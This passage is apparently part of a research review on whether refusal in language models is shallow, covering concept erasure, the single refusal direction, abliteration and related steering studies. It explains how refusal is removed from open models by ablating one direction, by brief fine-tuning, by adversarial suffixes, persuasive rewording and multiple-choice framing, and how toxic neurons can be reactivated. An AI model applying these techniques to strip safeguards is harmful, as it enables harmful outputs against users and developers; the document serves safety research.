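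The result for syntactic dependencies (relations such as subject and object) is much weaker than it looks. Removing 738 of 768 directions leaves only 30, and accuracy fell to 12.3% even when the removed directions were random. *Probing via Prompting* reports a similar problem with removing attention heads. Deleting the 96 of GPT-2's 144 heads that mattered most for recognising parts of speech raised the model's prediction loss from 3.42 to 7.21. Deleting 96 random heads raised it to 6.94, so more than nine tenths of the increase did not depend on which heads were chosen.

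Elazar and colleagues added a second control to test selectivity, meaning whether the removal had destroyed only the property in question. (Hewitt and Liang use the same word for a different quantity.) They gave the correct label back to the model as an extra input and retrained its final step, which should restore accuracy if nothing else had been destroyed. For coarse part of speech, accuracy returned to 97.3%, slightly above the original, partly because of the retraining. For dependencies it returned only to 73.8%, so the removal had destroyed other information as well.

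In these experiments, BERT's input included the word it was predicting, which is why its accuracy was 94% before anything was removed. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's own training, accuracy started at 57%, and removing part of speech lowered it to 33%. Removing the phrase boundaries, which had no effect in the first setting, now lowered accuracy, but only by 0.8 and 1.5 points. It may have had no effect in the first setting because BERT no longer used the boundaries by its last layer, where they were removed.

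Removing part-of-speech information reduced accuracy much more for some kinds of word than for others. With the word hidden, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" in one sentence and "of" with "say" in another. Its predictions no longer reflected what kind of word belonged in the gap, which matters most when the correct part of speech contains only a few words.

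### Erasing a concept with fewer directions

The count of 264 directions mostly reflects the method of removal, so it doesn't show that part of speech is embedded more deeply than something that needs one direction. Each round of probing finds directions that happen to separate the classes in the training data, and later rounds remove more and more that has little to do with grammar.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a removal prevents every linear classifier from doing better than one that ignores the activations if, and only if, it makes the average activation the same for every class. The "if" half holds because the usual loss functions are convex, so a linear classifier's expected loss can't be lower than it would be if each activation were replaced by its class average. When the averages are equal, that replacement makes all the activations identical,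 so the classifier can't use them to tell the classes apart.

For a concept with two classes, a single directional ablation is enough to satisfy this condition. If r is the difference-in-means direction and μ₁ and μ₂ are the class averages, the difference between the averages after ablation is

(μ₁ − μ₂) − r(r·(μ₁ − μ₂)) = (μ₁ − μ₂) − (μ₁ − μ₂) = 0

The calculation works for any yes-or-no concept and any model, on the data used to compute the averages. Subtracting one direction can hide the difference between positive and negative, true and false, or harmful and harmless from every linear classifier, however much processing went into telling them apart. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) hides a concept from every linear classifier while changing the activations as little as possible on average. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a two-class concept, LEACE also removes at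 most one direction, after rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in all directions.

A concept that is hidden from linear classifiers can still be present in the activations. Suppose that formal sentences have a projection of either −1 or +1 on some axis, in equal numbers, and informal ones have a projection of 0. Both classes average 0, so no linear classifier can use this axis, but two neurons could still tell the classes apart if one responded to large positive values and the other to large negative ones. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that a behaviour will stop. It follows from algebra that one direction is enough to equalise the averages, whereas the fact that refusal stops under ablation is a discovery about how models use their activations.

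In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with these lighter methods. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average of all the other classes to the average of that class. The figures below show BERT's accuracy at predicting a word it can see, which again started at 94.1%.

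| Property | Directions removed | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 86.9% | 90.2% |
| Fine part of speech | 45 | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Syntactic dependencies | 41 | 79.5% | 86.8% |

Removing equal numbers of random directions left accuracy at about 94% in every case. The dependency result, which was largely uninformative in 2020, now differs clearly from its control. Restoring the correct labels brought accuracy back to 96–97% for all three properties, so the lighter edits had destroyed little besides the grammar.

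Coarse part of speech also appeared much less important than before. Removing it had lowered performance by 32 points in 2020, but now lowered it by 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. Both of these methods still hid the property from linear probes, which scored 24 to 26% after the edits, below the 32% they would get by always guessing the most common class. Three methods that all hide the same property from linear probes can therefore differ eightfold in the damage they do, so any claim about the damage from removing a concept has to name the method.

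Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run of each experiment. They did not repeat the test on phrase boundaries, because the original data were unavailable and they expected to learn little from it. The finding that removing phrase boundaries does not hurt the model's performance still rests on the 2020 paper.

### If easy removal made a concept shallow

People who call refusal shallow because one direction controls it usually argue that the direction can be removed easily and with little apparent damage to anything else. By that standard, sentiment is a strong candidate for being shallow too. Removing one direction eliminates three quarters of a model's above-chance accuracy on film reviews, while removing random directions has almost no effect. Tigges and colleagues measured only the sentiment task, but if a wider test found little other damage, sentiment would also meet the standard.

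GPT-2 and Pythia both learned sentiment from ordinary text in pretraining. GPT-2 resolves negations while computing it, and Pythia gathers sentiment from several words at a comma. Some readers will still call sentiment shallow. If they do, then a shallow behaviour can draw on a lot of learned processing, and calling refusal shallow no longer implies that safety training added a thin layer to an otherwise unchanged model.

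If easy removal is instead not enough to show that a behaviour is shallow, perhaps because the model might recover the behaviour or because the processing behind it is still there, then the refusal direction does not settle whether refusal is shallow. It shows that one edit can remove refusal, but judging depth also requires evidence about what the edit leaves behind.

The results for BERT make it even harder to infer much from a removal that does little damage. Removing phrase boundaries did the least damage, probably because the model no longer used them at that layer. This is evidence about when BERT uses phrase boundaries, but it doesn't show how much computation is needed to find them. Part of speech is also linearly readable, yet removing it did real damage, mostly on small words like "the" and "and". Testing only nouns would have made the damage look fairly small.

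Unlike sentiment, truth and grammar, refusal comes from post-training. A model spends vastly more computation learning to predict text than learning to refuse, so refusal might well be easier to undo. But this argument depends on when and how the model learned to refuse, and it would be just as strong if nobody had ever found a refusal direction.

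## The single refusal direction and what it establishes

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* reports that the research began as a search for a refusal circuit, meaning the particular attention heads and neurons that lead a chat model to decline. Standard methods gave a rough outline of such a circuit but little insight into it. The researchers then turned to a simpler hypothesis, that many kinds of harmful prompts might all produce one intermediate feature and the model might refuse whenever that feature was present. The feature would then be a bottleneck, so erasing it should stop refusals and inserting it should cause them.

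### Finding and testing the direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) tested both predictions on 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Developers aligned some of these models by fine-tuning and others by preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons between answers.

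For each model, the researchers recorded activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations at every layer and at each template token between the user's instruction and the model's answer, which gave one candidate direction for every combination of layer and token. They discarded candidates that did not induce refusal when added, candidates whose ablation noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless instructions, and candidates from the last fifth of the layers. From the rest, they chose the candidate whose ablation best suppressed refusal on 32 further harmful instructions. They excluded the last layers because ablating a direction so close to the output could stop many refusals just by preventing the model from writing "I", the word with which those refusals begin.

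Arditi and colleagues screened the directions for strong effects and few side effects before the final tests, which affects what the results mean. The tests were not circular, because they used new prompts. Arditi and colleagues describe the paper as an existence proof rather than a careful study of how to extract the best direction. In their earlier post, they selected directions only for removing refusal, and adding those directions still induced refusal. The finding that adding a direction induces refusal therefore doesn't depend on the paper's screening.

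To test removal, they ablated the direction at every layer and token while the models answered 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench dataset, which covers ten categories such as malware, fraud and disinformation. They measured a refusal score, the share of answers that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and a safety score, the share that a separate classifier model judges safe. In Llama-3 8B, ablation lowered the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15.

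The two scores can conflict for the same answer. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, the edited Llama-3 70B wrote that it was happy to help and then explained that the Earth is round. The edited Qwen 72B began one answer with a refusal phrase but then complied.

To test whether the direction could induce refusal, they added the difference-in-means vector at a single layer while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse these too. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

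### Side effects

Arditi and colleagues then compared the edited models with the originals on standard benchmarks. MMLU tests knowledge of academic and professional subjects, ARC tests school science, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. The figures below are changes in percentage points for the largest model of each family.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
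|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

No score on the first three benchmarks moved by more than 1.5 points, and most changes are indistinguishable from noise. The one clear exception among the smaller models is Qwen 7B, which dropped from 48.1 to 41.8 on GSM8K and lost 2 points on MMLU.

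TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 3.2 points on average and by 5.9 in Yi 6B. In each of the five families, larger models had smaller falls. In Qwen, the fall shrank from 4.6 points at 1.8 billion parameters to 3.7, 2.5 and finally 1.4 at 72 billion. A table of only the largest models therefore shows this side effect where it is smallest.

Arditi and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA's questions come close to the kind that models refuse, because its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. One question asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B answered that the government does not lie about this. The edited model called it "the eternal question" and conceded that there was no definitive proof, but suggested why governments might hide the truth.

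The original answer corrects a false premise rather than refusing to answer. If ablation weakens the habit of correcting false premises, the direction represents more than the decision to decline harmful requests. It might represent a wider reluctance to go along with the user, or that the topic is sensitive, which could prompt both refusals and guarded answers. Ablation did not eliminate the habit, since the edited Llama-3 70B still corrected the user about the flat Earth.

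The fall in TruthfulQA scores does not seem to be specific to directional ablation. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning away a model's safety training also lowered its score. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) found that some of the attention heads involved in hallucination also contribute to refusal, which may be the reason. But it also found that steering a model towards truthfulness made it refuse less, so truthfulness and refusal don't simply rise and fall together. Shared heads could explain both results, since a change aimed at one disposition could shift the other in either direction. This evidence suggests a link between refusal and other dispositions, but not how strong it is. Scoring TruthfulQA's sensitive and neutral questions separately would be a better test.

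### Necessary and sufficient

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". One of the two experiments supports necessity and the other supports sufficiency, but each claim holds only under certain conditions.

The ablation experiment shows that refusal depends on the direction in these models and on these prompts. A second set of tests in the same paper shows how much the prompts matter. Arditi and colleagues gave the edited models 159 harmful requests from another dataset, HarmBench, and measured how often the models complied with and without their default system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation.

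| Edited model | Complied, no system prompt | Complied, default system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 79.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama-2 13B | 61.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 74.8% | 79.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 72B | 79.2% | 78.0% |

The Llama-2 system prompt instructs the model to give safe and ethical answers. With this prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model still failed to comply with more than 95% of the harmful requests after its refusal direction was removed. Giving the same prompt to the edited Qwen models made little difference. Arditi and colleagues suspect that Llama-2 responds more to system prompts. Someone who holds that the direction is necessary for refusal could also reply that the model was now following an explicit instruction instead of its trained disposition to refuse. That reply seems reasonable, but it implies that the model has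 another way to avoid harmful answers.

Whether the direction is necessary also depends on the kind of refusal. Besides harmful requests, models decline requests that are incomplete, exceed their abilities or treat them as human. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, ablated a direction derived from safety refusals in three older models, and the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests in these other categories. Researchers disagree about how many refusal directions there are. Joad and colleagues use the same two interventions as Arditi and colleagues, but say these interventions test whether a direction is relevant and do not establish that it causally mediates refusal.

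The addition experiment shows that the direction can trigger refusal in a model that already knows how to respond to it. Arditi and colleagues looked for the chat models' refusal directions in four of the corresponding base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. The base models' activations also lined up with the direction on harmful prompts and not on harmless ones. Yet base models, according to the paper, do not refuse harmful requests. If so, the signal was present without the behaviour, and safety training must have connected it to refusal. (Joad and colleagues cite work by Kissane and others which found that base models do refuse a substantial amount. In that case, some of the behaviour itself came before safety training.)

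Reblitz-Richardson gives a different account of where the direction comes from. He extracted one direction from the base OLMo-3 model and another from the finished chat model, and their cosine similarity was only 0.155. He concludes that post-training built the refusal direction largely afresh from a weak precursor. The two findings may be compatible, because they come from different models and because a chat model's direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base model without being the direction that separates them best. They leave open how much of the refusal signal safety training had to create.

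### What the two experiments leave out

As with sentiment, ablating or adding the refusal direction would give the same results however the model had computed the signal. Arditi and colleagues say they do not fully understand how the model computes it from harmful text or turns it into a refusal.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" examines one way the computation that produces the refusal direction can fail. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless to people, that bypasses refusal when added to the end of a harmful request. In Qwen 1.8B, one such suffix reduced the expression of the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request. The eight attention heads that contribute most to the direction normally attend to the instruction, but with the suffix present they attended to the suffix instead. This result, from one suffix in one small model,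 suggests that the signal depends on heads that read the request, but it does not show how the model recognises harm.

The format of a question can also keep the refusal signal from forming. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each with its answer options and again as an open question. The model often refused the open version but hardly ever the multiple-choice one. For questions that it mostly refused in open form, the cosine similarity between its activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12. With the options present, it was 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 for benign questions.

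Epifantsev and colleagues then disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to choosing an answer letter. The probability that the model would begin a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, while disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. So whether the same hazardous content activates the refusal direction depends on processing elsewhere in the model. An experimenter who looked only at the direction would miss the competing processes that determine whether it activates.

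The two experiments also don't identify everything the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues call its semantic meaning unclear. In one of their examples, adding the direction made Gemma refuse to discuss yoga and say that yoga was dangerous, so the direction may represent that the request is harmful, that the model should refuse, or both. Other researchers have since reported that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Neither experiment trains the edited model further, so they can't show whether refusal would come back.

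### The strongest case that refusal is shallow

Even with these limits, the result gives good reason to suspect that refusal is shallow. The edit removes only one direction from a space of thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues report that it costs less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model and needs no examples of harmful answers. It has a large effect in all 13 models, however their developers had aligned them, and most of the measured losses in other performance are small. It is hard to see how a behaviour that was deeply tied to the rest of the model could disappear while the scores for knowledge and arithmetic hardly moved.

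This argument has three premises, all about removing refusal: the edit is small, its effect is large and little else is lost. Arditi and colleagues also removed refusal from Llama-3 8B by briefly fine-tuning it on harmful examples, without using the refusal direction. The table compares the two methods. Its last two columns give the model's prediction loss (lower is better) on web text and on answers that the original model wrote.

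| Llama-3 8B | Refusal score | Safety score | Loss on web text | Loss on its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.97 | 2.348 | 0.195 |
| Directional ablation | 0.01 | 0.15 | 2.362 | 0.213 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.382 | 0.273 |

Fine-tuning removed refusal as thoroughly as removing the direction did, with slightly more damage. Someone who had seen only the fine-tuning results could make almost the same argument that refusal is shallow, without knowing whether it had a linear representation.

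A defender of the geometric argument could fairly say that linearity helps make the edit small. Because refusal has a linear representation, a simple difference of averages was enough to find an effective edit. But the experiment directly measures how small an edit removes refusal and how much the removal damages the model. Given those results, the linear encoding adds little evidence that refusal is shallow. If removing the direction had ruined the model's arithmetic, the representation would have been just as linear, but the case for shallowness would have collapsed.

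Reblitz-Richardson's version of the argument does rely on geometry. In OLMo-3, the refusal direction is nearly at right angles to moral content and is among the directions along which activations vary least. He describes refusal as a thin control that is easy to remove because it is separate from the model's moral understanding. This fits the finding that ablation left OLMo-3's moral judgement almost unchanged.

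Reblitz-Richardson's results for Llama-3.1-8B show why the angle between two directions is not enough to establish that refusal is separate from moral judgement. At the token where the model commits to an answer, the cosine similarity between the refusal and moral judgement directions is 0.10 in OLMo-3 and 0.08 in Llama, which suggests that the two should be at least as separate in Llama. But ablating the refusal direction in Llama lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 0.75 to 0.604, whereas ablating random directions left it at about 0.747. Ablating refusal in OLMo-3 did no real damage to moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson explains the difference by proposing that Llama's refusals draw on broad moral content and that Llama commits to them at an earlier layer.

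The refusal experiments provide considerable evidence that refusal is easy to remove, and some evidence that removing it does little damage to the model's other abilities. To count as shallow, a behaviour must also stay gone once removed, and the experiments provide no evidence about that.

### Newer models

The 13 models date from 2023 and 2024, and Arditi and colleagues warned that the finding might not hold for larger, later or proprietary ones. Researchers have since repeated parts of the experiment on newer open models, with mixed results.

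*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) applied the method to four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Ablation made all four comply with more harmful requests. However, refusal was less separable from general capabilities than in ordinary chat models, so the premise that ablation causes little measured loss of capability is weaker for reasoning models. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, Reblitz-Richardson found a refusal direction that points partly the same way as the direction for harm. This evidence is correlational, and he does not report running the causal test on this model that he ran on OLMo-3. He also found that changing the model's chain of thought could change its decision. When he inserted an argument that a harmful request was innocent, the model complied with six of ten requests that it normally refused.

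Epifantsev and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from both Llama-3.1 and Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3, the contrast between open and multiple-choice questions was weak and noisy, partly because the model refused few open questions, and they treat that result as only suggestive.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) offers the broadest comparison of how models respond to abliteration, the popular name for removing refusal by directional ablation. It compares recent models, including Olmo 3.1 (December 2025) and Qwen3.8 (August 2026), with their predecessors and finds that removal has not become uniformly harder. Four of the eight models in its main study rescale their components' outputs in a way that leaves direction-based edits incomplete. An edit could therefore fail on one of these models because of how the network normalises its activations, even if refusal were no more deeply embedded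 than before.

All these tests need access to a model's activations or weights, so outside researchers can run them only on open models. It is not publicly known whether the leading proprietary models have a comparable refusal direction.

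## The difference between a control point and what it controls

A control point is a place in a computation where a behaviour can be switched on or off. It can be small even when the behaviour is not. We can split a model's handling of a request x into two functions. The first, g(x), is everything the model does to turn the request into one number, the projection of its activation onto the refusal direction. The second, h(x, g(x)), is everything the later layers do with the request and that number to produce an answer. Directional ablation sets the number to zero, so the model computes h(x, 0) instead. This edit is the same size whether g checks for a few alarming words or analyses the whole request, and whether h produces a stock phrase or a tactful refusal in Portuguese.

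Ablation disconnects g from h without deleting either. Ablating activations while the model runs leaves every weight unchanged. Building the edit into the weights stops the matrices that write to the residual stream from writing along the refusal direction, but in a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, they can still write in the other 4,095 dimensions.

Evidence about what the model still represents, and can still use, once the refusals have stopped is more useful, but it is often missing from arguments based on low dimension. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, copied activations from a chat-tuned Llama-3.2-1B into its base model and measured how strongly the base model then favoured the answers people preferred. Four components of the activations at one middle layer reproduced nearly the whole effect, and Chaudhury concludes that alignment through preference tuning is a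 low-rank process. But the copied activations contain the results of all the tuned model's earlier layers, and four components may be enough to carry those results, however much computation produced them. The study is also small, with one pair of models and 80 pairs of answers.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

In the data used to find the refusal direction, harm and refusal nearly always coincide, so the direction could represent either. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) told the two apart using harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused. They studied the chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

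Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template that follows it, just before the model's answer. Both tokens come after the whole request, so the model could in principle represent harm or refusal at either. But when they deleted the template tokens, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama-2, from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 and from 96% to 59% in Llama-3. This suggested that the models form part of the decision to refuse at the template tokens.

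At each of the two tokens, they averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it answered. They then gave every exception a score:

s(x) = cos(x, μ_harmful) − cos(x, μ_harmless)

Here cos is the cosine similarity and the two μs are the averages. A positive score means the activation x is closer to the refused harmful requests. At the instruction token, harmful requests that the model had answered still scored as harmful on average, and harmless requests that it had refused scored as harmless. At the template token the pattern reversed, and the scores followed the model's response instead of the user's request. In Llama-2, the reversal appeared only in the later layers.

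Difference-in-means gives a harmfulness direction at the instruction token and a refusal direction at the template token. Adding either one can cause refusals. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests at its most effective layer, and the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama-2, but low similarity does not show that they do different things, so Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which the two directions should have opposite effects.

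In one experiment, a model read a user's request and had to answer "Certainly" or "No" when asked whether it could cause harm. For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the correct answer is "No", a word that would normally signal a refusal. Adding a direction that only promotes refusal should therefore keep the answer at "No", whereas adding one that makes the request seem harmful should change it to "Certainly". The harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", and the refusal direction generally left it at "No". When the request was harmful, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

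These results are good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, because a push towards refusing would have had the opposite effect. The evidence that the refusal direction doesn't affect judgement is weaker. When Zhao and colleagues subtracted that direction from harmful requests, the model still replied "Certainly", and they infer that it still judged the requests to be harmful. But they also found that subtracting the refusal direction tends to produce affirmative words, so the model might have replied "Certainly" even if its judgement had changed.

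### What the model still represents when refusal fails

Zhao and colleagues also used the score at the instruction token, averaged over all layers, to classify prompts that the models had handled wrongly. The first four columns below show the percentage classed as harmful among harmful prompts that the models answered, some of them disguised by a jailbreak (a technique for getting past refusal). The last column shows the same percentage for harmless requests that the models refused, so lower is better there.

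| Model | Plain harmful requests | Adversarial suffix | Persuasive rewording | Jailbreak template | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 93.9% | 100% | 41.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 59.3% | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.6% | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% | 8.4% |

When an adversarial suffix defeated refusal, the models nearly always still represented the prompt as harmful, as we would expect if the suffix had cut the connection between recognising harm and refusing. Persuasive rewording often caused recognition itself to fail. In Llama-2, 58% of the successful persuasive prompts scored as harmless.

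Of the plain requests that Llama-3 answered, 41% scored as harmless, as did 45% of those that Qwen2 answered. The score still carried information about harm in these models, since it flagged far fewer of the harmless requests as harmful, although the two sets of requests come from different datasets. So a disconnected control point explains only some failures of refusal.

Fine-tuning against refusal separated the models' harmfulness scores from their behaviour more clearly. After training on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, the models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed. The representation of refusal hardly changed either, which is harder to explain. If the refusal signal was still present, training may have changed how later layers respond to it. Alternatively, an average over all layers may be too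 coarse to show a change at the few that matter.

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found this gap between recognition and refusal in other languages. Probes could still separate harmful from harmless requests in languages such as Turkish and Hindi, in which the models often failed to refuse. As with any probe, this doesn't establish that the models use the information.

The position of a token also affects what a probe can find. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that harm in the middle of a response is much easier to detect at inserted assistant-header tokens than at the response's own tokens. Even a single word from the header worked far better than a line break. If Zhao and colleagues are right about template tokens, some of the signal at these tokens may reflect a readiness to refuse as well as recognition of harm.

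### Small vectors and large gains in reasoning

Researchers have also found control points for mathematical reasoning, an ability few people would call shallow. Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used this method on four open models, but froze all the weights and trained only one steering vector per layer. On GSM8K, the vectors raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same accuracy it reached when all its weights were trained. The base version reached 70.4% with vectors and 76.5% with full training.

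Part of the base models' improvement probably comes from presenting answers in the required format. Sinii and colleagues counted only answers that appeared in a required box, and the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B both scored about 1%. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) used a language model as the grader, and the same two models scored 46% and 52%.

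In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a follow-up to their earlier work, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at a single layer and studied how it worked. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the untrained and fully trained models. Its main effect was to make the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the corresponding word was "Step", and the vector's effect was weaker.

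The word "To" contains no mathematics, so it presumably raises accuracy by beginning the kind of sentence that leads into a worked solution, which the model can already write. Vectors at earlier layers must have worked differently, since their effect on the final activations had a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 with that of the last-layer vector.

Venhoff and colleagues tested more directly whether base models already have the skills that reasoning models use. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer while a reasoning model processes the same text. Wherever the two models predict different next tokens, a classifier reads the reasoning model's activations and picks one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. The hybrid then steers the base model with a vector that induces that kind of step.

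For four reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrid recovered an average of 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model while steering only about 5 to 12% of tokens. Steering raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on GSM8K from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the reasoning model. On the harder MATH500, it raised accuracy from 61.1% to 81.8%, compared with 95.8%. When Venhoff and colleagues replaced the steering vectors with random ones of the same length in two of the model pairs, the hybrid did worse than the base model alone.

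The method worked badly for distilled models, which had learned to reason by imitating another model's solutions. The paper reports an average recovery of 11% for them, but that figure seems to include a model trained with both distillation and reinforcement learning. The four purely distilled models average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues think that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, whereas distillation teaches it new ones. They add that their vectors may have failed to capture what distillation changed.

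The steering vectors are simpler than the process that controls them, because the hybrid needs the whole reasoning model to determine when to steer and in which direction. The hybrid is therefore good evidence that the base model can already perform the steps, but much weaker evidence that a simple trigger could organise them.

Small updates can also work when a model is trained by imitation. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, changing each weight matrix only by a matrix of rank one. On three benchmarks, this recovered 73 to 90% of the improvement from training all the weights. This seems to conflict with the poor results for distilled models, but the two experiments may differ because a rank-one update is more flexible than a steering vector. The network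 had 448 such updates, and the effect of each depended on the input. Ward and colleagues also tried steering along the directions they had found, but the results were inconclusive.

Reasoning isn't shallow just because a few steering vectors can improve it. Removing the vectors takes away the improvement and damages nothing else. The ability to solve problems stays in the frozen weights, and another short training run could bring the improvement back. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed smaller updates to reach 95% of their best performance. If a small update were a sign of shallow reasoning, larger models would reason more shallowly. A better explanation is that they have more for the update to draw on.

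The parallel with refusal is imperfect, because these experiments add a behaviour and the refusal experiments remove one. But these experiments do show that a small intervention can control a behaviour that depends on a lot of learned processing. Whether refusal is such a behaviour depends on what safety training changed in the model.

### Evidence of shallowness that does not depend on geometry

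Some of the best evidence that safety training is shallow comes from what it leaves in place. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 medium to avoid toxic language, using pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. They first looked for the neurons that produced the toxic language. Each neuron adds

σ(x · k) v

to the residual stream, where the key k determines how strongly the neuron responds to the activation x, σ is a fixed non-linear function, and the value v is what the neuron writes. The values of some neurons promote insults and swear words.

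Preference training reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but hardly changed the toxic neurons. Every part of the network kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original weights. Many tiny changes across the layers added up to a shift in the activations, which then matched the toxic keys less closely. The model kept its capacity for toxic language but learned to bypass it.

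To undo the training, Lee, Bai and colleagues multiplied the keys of just seven toxic neurons by ten, so that even a weak match produced a strong response. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, while the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. This case for shallowness depends on how little it took to restore the old behaviour, not on whether the avoidance of toxicity has a linear representation. The change from training was spread over many layers, so a diffuse change can be as fragile as one that passes through a single control point. The result comes from one small, old model and concerns a disposition much simpler than refusal.

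Training does not always spread its changes in this way. Lee, Bai and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Jain and others, in which fine-tuning on artificial tasks added a thin "wrapper" in the late layers. They suspect that their own method spread the change because it penalises departures from the original model. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) studies safety training in another artificial setting, examining how the activations of safe and unsafe inputs form separate clusters and which weight changes cause this.

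Evidence about the model's outputs does without activations altogether. The divergence that Qi and colleagues measured between aligned and base models, at token t of a harmful answer, is

D_t = KL( p_aligned(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p_base(· | x, y_<t) )

Here x is the request, y_<t is the harmful answer up to token t, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens. Suppose only two first words are possible, "I" and "Sure". The aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If at a later token the aligned model gives two options probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the base model gives them 0.75 and 0.25, the divergence is about 0.007.

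The real models followed this pattern, so safety training had changed how they began an answer far more than how they continued a harmful one. This is direct evidence that the learned response is shallow in one respect, but Qi and colleagues note that the depth of safety training may have dimensions besides position in the response.

In the reasoning experiments, the single word "To" produced a large gain in accuracy because the model could build on it. Similarly, even if a change affects only the first words of a refusal, the model could be using a developed understanding of harm to decide when to say them, and the divergence measure would not detect that understanding.

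How far safety training reaches past the first tokens of an answer also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared how strongly standard preference training and a staged version suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the staged version, which also made the models harder to exploit with a harmful opening.

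### Separating recognition from refusal

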